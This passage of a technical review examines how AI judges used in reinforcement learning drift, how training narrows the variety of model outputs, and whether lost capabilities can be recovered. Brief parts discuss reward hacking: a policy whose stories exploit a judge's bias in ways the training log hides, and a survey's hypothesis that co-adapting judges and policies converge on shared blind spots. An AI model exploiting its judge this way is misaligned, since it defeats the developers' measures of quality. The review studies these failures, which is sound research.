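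By step 800, the judge's agreement with the editors has recovered, even though nearly every story now has the ending that editors dislike. In most pairs, both stories have that ending, so the judge's bias no longer decides between them. A developer who compared only new stories with one another would think the problem had gone away. Pairing each new story with one from before training would reveal the problem, because the judge would agree with the editors on only about 25% of those pairs.

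*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes an anchor test for individual criteria, to show whether a judge has started applying the same words differently. The survey acknowledges that the test still needs empirical validation. Its evidence for such drift includes EvoLM, a system whose rubrics went from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to stating that the answer is 144. But the rubrics' wording changed in that example, so it doesn't show that a judge began applying the same words differently.

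### When judging and writing share weights

If one model both writes and judges, every update to its writing can also change its judging. Its judging can improve, as it did for Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model, but the two jobs can also interfere with each other.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) tested this with a 3-billion-parameter coding model and 311 short Python problems. Training updated only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights equal to about 1% of the model. In one run, the model learned only from whether its programs passed their tests. In the other, it also learned to pick the better of two programs and to repair failing ones, and this extra training updated the same adapter.

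| After five rounds | Tests only | With extra lessons |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Training programs that passed | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| First-attempt success on HumanEval, a separate benchmark | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Average length of training outputs, in tokens | About 180 | 95 |

The original model also scored 79.6% on HumanEval. The run with extra lessons moved 34 times as far from that model, despite the stronger KL penalty. After a sixth round, its pass rate in training reached a new high of 69.6%, but its HumanEval score was still below the original model's. Its outputs had shrunk from 185 tokens in the first round to 86.

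The reward came from running the programs, so this experiment doesn't include a drifting judge. It shows that training on different tasks can interfere within shared weights, which is one way a shared judge could drift. The difference on HumanEval is about four problems out of 164, from one random seed, so the changes in KL divergence and length are stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy. The second run also took more training steps, and repair was weighted twenty times as heavily as comparing programs. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest giving the two tasks separate adapters, but they haven't tested this.

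### Changing the rubric as the policy changes

A developer can also keep the same judging model and update the rubric it uses. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) does this at every training step. For each prompt, a language model compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It lists differences the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new weighted criteria, which join the existing ones for that step.

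One prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses that mention this both get nine points, even if one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing them could produce a new criterion that rewards the second response. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with criteria added this way gave improvements of up to 8% over the original human-written rubrics. Some of the tests used held-out rubrics without any of the new criteria, which helps guard against a policy that improves only by criteria that change along with it.

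Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect an update:

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \leq \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\; \|w_I\|_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update direction under a complete rubric, $g_R$ is the direction under the current one, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. If criteria worth 10 points are missing and the comparisons recover 4 of them, the limit falls by 40%. The derivation assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, so it leaves out any quality that criteria can't capture. It also doesn't cover the case where a new criterion is wrong.

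Changing the rubric also makes the training log harder to interpret. The evaluator still scores all responses within a group on the same criteria, so their advantages are comparable, but the average rewards at steps 100 and 200 are based on different criteria. A fall in reward might mean that the policy got worse or that the rubric got stricter.

### Does an updated judge train a better policy?

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, trains the model that writes the criteria. This model reads eight of the policy's responses to a prompt and writes weighted yes-or-no criteria, which a frozen model applies.

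The generator receives one reward for criteria that split the eight responses. If a fraction $v$ of them meets a criterion, the reward is $v(1-v)$, which is 0.25 for an even split and zero when all of them pass. This reward is the same whether the criterion favours the better or the worse half, so the generator receives a second reward when its criteria put seven older responses in the same order as an existing ranking.

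| What the generator learned from | Average accuracy on six preference benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.8% |
| The older ranked responses only | 52.7% |
| Splitting current responses only | 56.9% |
| Both | 58.1% |

Learning to split responses helped more than learning from the rankings, even though splitting carries no information about which response is better. This may be partly because these benchmarks count a tie as a mistake, so a generator gains accuracy just by breaking ties. The generator also starts as a general language model, and its initial judgments of which response is better are probably right more often than not.

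To test for staleness, the researchers trained a generator on the starting policy's responses and used it to train an improved policy. They then trained the generator further, either on more of the starting policy's responses or on the improved policy's. The improved policy's responses produced a better generator, while further training on the starting policy's sometimes made it worse. The researchers also continued training the improved policy with either the old generator or the updated one, and the updated one led to larger gains on all four benchmarks, including one for writing.

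The first comparison is cleaner because both generators had a second round of training. In the second, the updated generator had both more training and fresher examples than the old one, so either could explain the difference. Training a policy with the generator that had extra practice on old responses would have helped separate the two explanations, but the researchers didn't report such a run. Other models scored the policies, although a version of the method also increased searches and positive user behaviour in a live test on WeChat's search service.

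### Labels that don't come from the judge

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) updates a judge without using its own verdicts as labels. One model writes tasks, a second answers them, and the judge, an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, scores the answers. In each round, the judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them. In half of the pairs, an answer from the model trained to answer tasks ranks above one from the model trained to write them. In the other half, an answer assembled from solutions to several subtasks ranks above one written in a single attempt.

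These labels aren't always right. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers and agreed with 87.9% of the first kind of label at the start, but only 21.1% of the second kind. Since the judge learned from equal numbers of each, Claude agreed with only about 55% of its initial labels overall. Agreement with the second kind passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%, while agreement with the first kind fell to about 66%.

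| Judge | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, frozen | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, updated | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, frozen | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| 3 billion parameters, updated | 52.6 | 22.3 |

Updating the larger judge raised the overall average from 34.5 to 37.6. The policy trained with the frozen judge kept pace for three rounds and then stopped improving, while the policy trained with the updated judge kept improving for ten. Chu and colleagues conclude that the first policy had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. The smaller judge's results don't fit this explanation well, because when both judges were frozen, the smaller one trained a better policy on open-ended tasks.

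They also ran what amounts to an anchor test on RM-Bench, a fixed set of response pairs with known better answers. The judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to about 94%, and the gain was largest, at nearly five points, on pairs where the better response had the plainer style. So the updates seem to have reduced this judge's bias toward polished responses. But RM-Bench doesn't contain the policy's latest answers, and no people assessed those answers.

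The rule about subtasks looks doubtful for fiction. In one example, the model divides a character sketch of a mysterious aristocrat into appearance, social status, personality, backstory and, finally, "Craft the tone and style of the character sketch". The judge learns to rank the version assembled from these subtasks higher, though there's little reason to expect it to have a better voice, since a voice has to run through the whole sketch.

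### When people change their standards

People's standards can change too. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues described *criteria drift*, which they noticed while building a tool that helps people write automated checks. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changes their criteria. An editor might read forty ghost stories before she thinks to ban inherited houses from them. Some criteria depend on the outputs people see, so no one can write a complete list in advance.

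*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found evidence of such a shift in 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The analysis used only models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that marked both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting is an unlikely explanation. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start.

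This is fairly good news for training methods that use comparisons. If people become equally harsh about every answer, the order of the answers stays the same, and so do GRPO's advantages. A reward model trained on labels such as "acceptable" would be less reliable, because the word meant something different in 2023 than in 2024. However, the flat trend is an average over all kinds of prompts, and the data contain no text. Voters may have come to dislike a particular style without changing how often the stronger model won.

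Chen and colleagues also show how to correct for the shift. They estimated each month's change in harshness from votes on other unchanged models and subtracted it, which reduced the average model's monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

Evaluators' standards can loosen as well as tighten. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves. The researchers fitted a model evaluator to the first wave's ratings, and the AI-generated ideas selected for the second wave scored 0.29 points higher. But one idea that appeared unchanged in both waves rose by 0.44 points, and correcting for that rise eliminated the apparent improvement. The correction relies on a single idea, and the confidence interval for the corrected difference runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest real gain is still possible.

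### Stale judges and shared mistakes

A fixed judge can fall behind the policy, but a judge that adapts without outside evidence may settle on mistakes it shares with the policy. Suppose both come from a model that rates ghost stories higher when they explain the ghost. The policy writes more explanations, the judge scores them highly, and the developer updates the judge on its own choices. The reward rises, and successive versions of the judge agree with one another more often. The training log would show no sign of a problem, even if readers preferred the ghost unexplained.

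In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues hypothesise that judges and policies that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots. This is plausible, and rewards based on a model's own majority answer can collapse in a similar way, but the experiments on updated judges haven't tested it. *J-Zero* shows that updating its judge helped compared with freezing it, but doesn't include a comparison with a judge that learns from its own verdicts. The benefit of avoiding the judge's own labels is therefore still a conjecture.

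Outside evidence can also become outdated. DynamicRubric's ranked responses come from older models, and once the policy writes better responses than those, the rankings may not help distinguish its better new responses from its worse ones. In production, the researchers refresh the rankings. Paid experts could also supply new evidence.

### Why drift in taste is harder to notice

Researchers could see those policies getting worse by checking Atari game scores and running tests on the Python programs. A story's voice has no comparable objective measure, so measuring how well a judge assesses it requires asking readers, who disagree with one another.

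That means small changes take a lot of data to detect. If a judge's agreement with readers fell from 71% to 68%, a developer would need about 1,900 fresh pairs at each of the two checkpoints for the difference to be twice its standard error. Even then, the agreement might have fallen because the judge became less reliable, the stories became harder to tell apart, or readers' tastes changed. To find out which, the developer would have to collect more judgements from people whose standards may also be changing.

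*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes between failures that no available signal could reveal and failures that a monitor could reveal if someone installed it. The shrinking Python programs belong to the second kind because counting tokens exposed them. A repeated wet object on the stairs does too, once somebody has noticed it and can search for it. A gradual flattening of voice is closer to the first kind if every available signal comes from judges that can't recognise voice. This is an argument from definitions, and none of these experiments tracked a judge's sensitivity to voice during training.

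## Does training on AI judgements narrow the range of outputs?

A judge that scores single stories accurately can still miss that a model's stories are becoming more alike. Suppose one model writes 100 ghost stories about an inherited house, each deserving an 8 out of 10, and another writes 100 equally good stories with 100 different premises. Both earn an average reward of 8, because the judge scores one story at a time and variety is a property of the whole set. Comparing stories in pairs doesn't solve this if the judge is asked only which is better.

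The KL penalty is the one part of the usual training objective that favours variety. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, split it into two parts:

$$-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

The first part of the KL penalty rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many outputs, and the second rewards it for producing outputs to which the reference model assigns high probability. Because the coefficient β multiplies both parts, a developer who lowers it to let the policy improve also weakens the reward for variety.

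### Measuring variety

$H$ in that formula is *entropy*. If a model's outputs fall into kinds with probabilities $p_i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of kinds. A model that sets its ghost stories equally often in a house, a school, a ship and an office has an effective number of 4. If 70% are set in a house and 10% in each of the others, the number is about 2.6. A related measure is the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ in kind, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which falls from 0.75 to 0.48 in this example.

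It is hard to decide which outputs count as different when measuring their range. Two stories may both be set in a house but have nothing else in common. For prose, researchers often represent each text's meaning as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and measure the cosine similarity between lists, which is at most 1. The *Vendi score* converts the similarities within a set into an effective number of distinct meanings, so 16 identical outputs score 1 and 16 unrelated ones score 16. Counting distinct words and phrases takes less computation, but it can miss repetition when a model tells the same story in different words.

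These measures describe one model at a time. To compare models, a researcher can measure the *surprisal* of one model's answers, which is how unexpected they are given the other models' answers. An answer has a surprisal of 1 bit if it makes up half of the other models' answers, and 6 bits if it makes up 1/64 of them. A model that constantly repeats itself can still have high surprisal if the other models rarely give the same answers.

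### How a 60% preference becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of judgements favour story A over story B, and the starting model writes the two equally often. Reward models usually fit such data with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred:

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A 60% preference for A requires a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. In the optimal policy, this difference multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.41/\beta} = (0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. When β is 0.1, this factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the policy produces A about 98% of the time.

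Slocum and colleagues prove the general result for two outputs, where $p$ is the share of judgements that favour $y$:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows A's share under the optimal policy when the starting split is again even.

| Judgements favouring A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
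| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues argue that training would settle on one of two synonyms even if people hardly cared which. That holds if people slightly prefer one and β, the weight on the KL penalty, is small, but if the two are exactly tied, training doesn't change their starting probabilities.

The effect compounds over a whole story. Suppose a story has ten independent choices, such as setting, narrator and type of ending, each with two options that start out equally likely. That makes 1,024 equally common kinds of story. If 60% of judgements favour one option in each choice, the preferences add up, and β is 0.1, then 84% of the optimal policy's stories make the majority choice all ten times. The effective number of kinds falls from 1,024 to about 2.4. This takes only a small shift from the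 starting policy, with a KL divergence of about 6, roughly the same as picking the best of 1,000 answers.

This arithmetic is the same whether people or a model made the judgements, but the percentages may differ. Where people split 60 to 40, a single judging model may favour A 90% of the time. The trained model would then produce B about once in 3.5 billion samples. Keeping the judge's uncertainty in the labels, as Lee and colleagues do, limits this effect, though even with labels that match the 60/40 split, the trained model would produce A 98% of the time.

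Real training runs usually stop before they reach the optimal policy, but Slocum and colleagues still saw the expected kind of repetition. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human preferences and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. It often named the doctor Amelia. However, the starting model was already instruction-tuned, so it may have repeated certain names before this training.

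### When the judge has no favourite

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out the relative probability of any two outputs in the optimal policy:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.001, a reportedly common value, a score difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring output about $10^{43}$ times as likely as one that was equally likely before training, even if the difference is noise.

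If the judge scores two kinds of output equally, training keeps them in their original ratio. For example, if the starting model writes 15 stories about haunted houses for each one about a haunted photocopier, the trained model will too. With β at 0.1, the photocopier stories would have to score 0.27 points higher for the two kinds to become equally common.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they require a varied policy to give *all* high-scoring outputs a high probability, which is a demanding standard. Training left the policy's range among the good stories unchanged, so their title is more justified when scores are unequal than when they are equal.

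The route to the optimum may be worse than the optimum itself. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealised policy with a separate adjustable weight for each outcome and no KL penalty. As training proceeds, the ratio between outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

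where $a$ is the advantage. Suppose house stories make up 40% of outputs and photocopier stories 20%, and both score 1. The other 40% are failures that score 0. The average score is 0.6, so both kinds of good story have an advantage of 0.4. But the house stories get a push of 0.16 and the photocopier stories only 0.08, because the policy samples the first kind twice as often. The more common kind pulls further ahead although the judge has no preference.

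A run of ordinary length need not end in collapse, although Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable. As the failures disappear, the average score approaches 1, the advantages shrink towards zero and the ratio between the two kinds of good story nearly stops changing. The result also depends on how the update is idealised. If an update changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage, as Ye and Benton assume, the probabilities of both kinds would grow by the same factor and the ratio would stay at two to one.

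Experiments with real networks suggest that rewarding correct answers equally does narrow a model's outputs. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built tasks with several correct answers, such as colouring a graph, and programs to identify which answer a model gave. Every correct answer earned the same reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three algorithms on five kinds of task. In 14 of the 15 combinations, two of its correct answers to the same problem became less likely to differ. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so for as few as 22. The experiments used no AI judge, so a judge's preferences can't explain this loss.

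### Do different models converge on the same outputs?

If training exaggerates small preferences, models from different companies might come to favour the same outputs. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They saw this as an example of two wider problems: each model repeats itself, and different models give similar answers.

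Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had another model label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%. Many other comparisons, including glaciers and candles, appeared less often. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers that Jiang's team shared with them, and weaving in only 3.3%.

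So the claim of two clusters was wrong, but one dominant metaphor with several much less common alternatives is hardly more varied. The alternatives also often came from answers that listed several metaphors for the user to choose from. Among answers that gave only one, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. A better defence of the models is that time was an unusually favourable example for the original claim, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer's team tested.

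Their other objection affects more of the evidence. Jiang and colleagues treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. But when Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20–32% of pairs also passed that threshold. Any two metaphors about time, for example, share a topic and a format, which makes their embeddings similar. Pairs in the original data passed the threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. It is unclear how much of it is specific to models, because nobody collected human answers to the same prompts.

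*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking models for a single word. The survey put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. In 28 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of responses. When asked to pick any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

Published data on people's answers exist for 20 of the categories, and the models were more concentrated in 18 of them.

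| Share taken by the most common answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A tree (oak) | 31% | 95% |
| Average over 20 categories | 36% | 69% |
| Average over 14 categories, one vote per model | 34% | 75% |

The last row matters because each person contributed one answer, while most models contributed eight. The comparison is still rough because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only each person's first. But the gap is large, and it doesn't depend on how anyone defines similar meaning.

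Naming a tree is very different from writing a story, and the survey doesn't measure tone or style. Models may also converge less on harder tasks. In d'Aliberti's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved graph-colouring problems correctly on all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at the same problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two models together covered more solutions than either did alone, because they had settled on different ones.

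### Where in training the variety goes

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of output diversity across training stages, which can't be done with finished models alone. It uses the checkpoints that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, published after each stage. The study sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 kinds of task and compared the average semantic distance between outputs with that of the base model. The changes below are in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set at 100%.

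| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss of variety. The Think version learned from the outputs of just two models, which probably explains why its variety fell so steeply. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and regained some variety by learning from a broader set of examples. Preference training then removed much of that gain, and both versions ended up with nearly the same variety.

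For stories, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 out of a possible 16. The Think version's vocabulary became much more varied over the same period, so a count of distinct phrases would have shown an increase in diversity.

In these pipelines, reinforcement learning could greatly reduce variety on tasks where its reward applied. On grade-school maths problems, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37 points of the Instruct version's variety. The rewards were checkable and mostly unrelated to fiction, and the model trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all its variety in stories. However, an AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, so training had barely changed its story-writing. Training against a judge of fiction would put the same kind of pressure on variety in stories.

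The favourites seem to come from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave the opening of a metaphor about time to three base models, which had not been through instruction tuning or preference training. With a bare prompt, Llama 3.1's completions included rubber bands and worms. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, 87% of its metaphors were about rivers. The other two models' metaphors were mostly about thieves (85% and 76%).

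Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on other topics. This brought out a preferred comparison for four of the five topics tested. Adding one example of a comparison the model already favoured strengthened that preference, but adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no effect. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That conclusion is limited, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor did teach it to the model, and commercial fine-tuning sets are thousands of times larger.

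Schaeffer's objection about thresholds also weakens part of Fortier and colleagues' evidence. They report that after supervised fine-tuning, the answers to most prompts had an average similarity above 0.7. But Schaeffer's team, using the same embedding model and prompts from the same collection, found that answers with different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70–0.72. The experiments that counted rivers and thieves don't have this problem.

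Parikh's one-word test supports the same division between the stages. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the entropy of answers fell from 3.19 bits in the base model to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 1.15 after preference training and 1.09 after reinforcement learning. This is roughly equivalent to going from nine equally likely answers to two and a half, and then to two. Some of the first drop comes from learning to answer the question at all. But when Parikh measured the probabilities of about six popular answers per category directly, the base model already ranked the panel's favourite first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning made the model give its own favourite more often but didn't raise that 68% figure.

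Later training doesn't always strengthen a favourite. The same base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, the fine-tuned model picked it 14% of the time, and later stages cut this to 2%. DeepSeek's models provide a larger example. Version 3.2 descends from the same pretrained model as an earlier release, yet its answers had twice the surprisal (3.23 bits compared with 1.61), mostly because it sampled more widely from its alternatives.

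Evidence about style is more limited. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared the frequency of 24 markers, such as headers and the phrase "delve into", in four base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and found no significant differences. The study had only four pairs, and average changes ranged from a 14% fall to a thirteenfold rise, so the result is weak evidence either way.

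### How much of this evidence concerns AI feedback?

Very little of it isolates AI feedback.

| Evidence | What trained the models |
|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues' stories | Human preferences |
| d'Aliberti and colleagues' training runs | Rewards from programs |
| Karouzos and colleagues' Olmo checkpoints | Answers written by other models, then mixed preference data, then rewards from programs |
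| Fortier and colleagues' fine-tuning | Example answers, with no reward |
| The time metaphors and the one-word survey | Many different pipelines, often undisclosed |

The closest thing to a measurement is the 23 points that the Instruct version of Olmo lost in preference training. Some of its preference pairs came from a GPT model's judgements, but others didn't, and Karouzos and colleagues didn't separate the two. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same pairs of stories, once with people's choices and once with an AI judge's, and then compare the variety of the two versions' outputs.

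AI feedback may well do worse in such a test because readers disagree with one another, which keeps the percentages in the formula closer to 50, while a single judging model applies the same preferences to every pair. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that judges from different companies agreed with one another more than with people, so models trained against such judges may converge on similar outputs. However, Motwani and colleagues' policy repeated phrases less after training on an AI judge's comparisons. Its starting model was small and repetitive, so variety and quality could improve together.

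### Was the lost variety worth keeping?

Some of the variety in a base model's outputs consists of mistakes. If half of its answers to a maths problem are wrong in different ways, removing them lowers every measure of variety but is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss in variety came from removing mistakes by measuring variety again among correct outputs only. On instructions with checkable requirements, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing. In mathematics, 57–64% remained, and on one of two programming benchmarks, less than 10% did. Fortier and colleagues cite work by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-trained models could be more varied than base models once quality was taken into account.

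The same argument applies to preferences. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the human data used by Slocum and colleagues, who note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If A is the better answer and 40% of raters chose B because they weren't paying attention, a policy that writes A 98% of the time has corrected their mistake, much as a majority vote would.

Stories have no set of correct outputs to check. An AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct versions' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time, so a person who wants one story is probably better off with the trained model, but someone who reads fifty, or an editor choosing among submissions from fifty users, may not be. If 40% of readers like a ghost to be left unexplained, the formula treats that preference the same way as a 40% error rate.

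## Are the missing capabilities lost or only harder to bring out?

Fifty ghost stories in the same voice don't show whether the model can still write in another. Most measurements of variety rely on plain requests, which show only what a model does by default. Testers have to try harder to bring out a capability to find out whether it has survived.

### A ladder of tests

The model wrote one ghost story in five in a deadpan voice before training and almost none afterwards. A tester can try increasingly strong methods of bringing the voice back.

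| Test | If deadpan stories appear | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a ghost story, many times | The voice is still in the model's default range | It is rarer by default, and perhaps worse off than that |
| Ask for a deadpan ghost story, in several wordings | Only the default has changed | The voice is harder to elicit, or gone |
| Add sample passages to the prompt | The model can still use the voice, or can at least copy it | Prompting may not be enough |
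| Fine-tune on a few deadpan stories | The voice survived, or the model relearned it | This is strong evidence of erosion |
| Give other models the same fine-tuning | The cost of teaching them separates survival from relearning | The examples may be too few or too poor |

The tester should run every test on the reference model too. With the same prompt, sample passages might bring out the voice in 60% of the trained model's stories but 95% of the reference model's, and the 60% alone would make the recovery look better than it is. A failed prompt never proves that a capability is gone, because a better prompt might have worked.

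Fine-tuning has the opposite problem, since enough examples will teach a model almost anything. Suppose the reference model needs 50 example stories before editors find its deadpan voice reliable, and a similar model that never had the voice needs 2,000. If the trained model needs 60, it has lost very little. If it needs 1,900, it has lost most of the voice, even though fine-tuning eventually worked. Models with no deadpan narrators in their training data are hard to find, so a tester might have to use an invented style to estimate how many examples it takes to learn a voice from scratch.

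The second test is harder to pass for qualities that are hard to put into words. A user who wants a deadpan story can ask for one, but a user who only feels that the prose is lifeless may not know what to ask for. A change in the model's default therefore hurts this user more, even if the model has lost no capability.

### What base models do better

West and Potts (2025) provide the best-known evidence for loss in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four versions that had undergone post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Three used Tulu 3, an open recipe, and the fourth was Meta's own Instruct model.

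For the poetry test, three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. In separate tasks, crowdworkers compared 15 poems on each topic, five from each version, for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it wrote the preferred poem on one topic. Its coffee poem was about adenosine and excited synapses, while the other two versions wrote about rich aromas in the morning.

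West and Potts conclude that common post-training recipes erode capabilities, but the poetry test can't show that. The prompts asked only for a short poem on a topic, and nobody checked whether the trained models could write an original poem when asked for one. The test also had only four contests, each won by the best of a model's five poems. The typical base-model poem was unpopular, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15.

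Their explanation is that raters like pleasant poems, so training on preferences favours pleasantness over originality. Preference had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness but only −0.08 with originality. By the covariance rule, preferences like these would put hardly any direct pressure on originality at first. The loss may have come from supervised fine-tuning instead, or from a conflict between pleasant and original writing that appears only later in training.

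The other tests come closer to showing that the models fail even when the request is clear. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 10, with every number equally likely, the trained models strongly favoured 7. The 70-billion-parameter versions also played hide-and-seek against a program that had access to their probabilities and always searched the most likely spot.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rounds won |
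|---|---|
| Ideal random player | About 85% |
| Base | 75.5% |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | 53.1% |
| Tulu, preference-trained version | 34.9% |
| Tulu, full recipe including reinforcement learning | 33.2% |
| Meta's Instruct | 31.0% |

The trained models had become predictable even where predictability made them lose. But the prompts were all short and contained no worked examples, so the results cover only the weakest attempts to bring out the missing capabilities.

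### Asking for several answers at once

When West and Potts changed the number test slightly, asking for ten random numbers in one reply, the trained models used the numbers far more evenly. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tulu versions were closer to an even spread than the base model was, so they could evidently still produce numbers other than 7.

The trained models did this mostly by avoiding repeats. A random list of ten numbers from 0 to 10 typically has about three repeats, and so did the base model's lists, but the trained models' lists most often had none. Avoiding repeats makes a list of numbers less random, though it is useful in a list of ten story ideas.

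In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, the user also asks for several answers at once. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user requests, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one according to those probabilities. The rationale is that human raters favour familiar text, so preference training hides less typical answers. The method changes no weights, so any variety it brings out must still have been available to the model.

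The probabilities may contribute little to the effect of verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for many answers at once, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, the original verbalized prompt covered 89.3% of the possible answers with a small Llama model and 77.6% with GPT-4o. The plain request for many answers covered 92.4% and 92.8%, respectively. Coverage is also a poor measure of stylistic variety, because a model can tell 100 different jokes in the same voice.

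### Asking for the opposite view

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes a change in a model's default behavior from a loss of *steerability*, the model's ability to take a different view when prompted to. The study used 2,953 multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers, which reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural values.

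For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, which made twelve runs per set-up. They then tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, which they had left out of training. One prompt gave no instructions about values. Another described one end of the value and told the model to answer accordingly. A third tested recognition by asking which answer expressed that end. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both ends, so a model that always gave the same answer would score zero.

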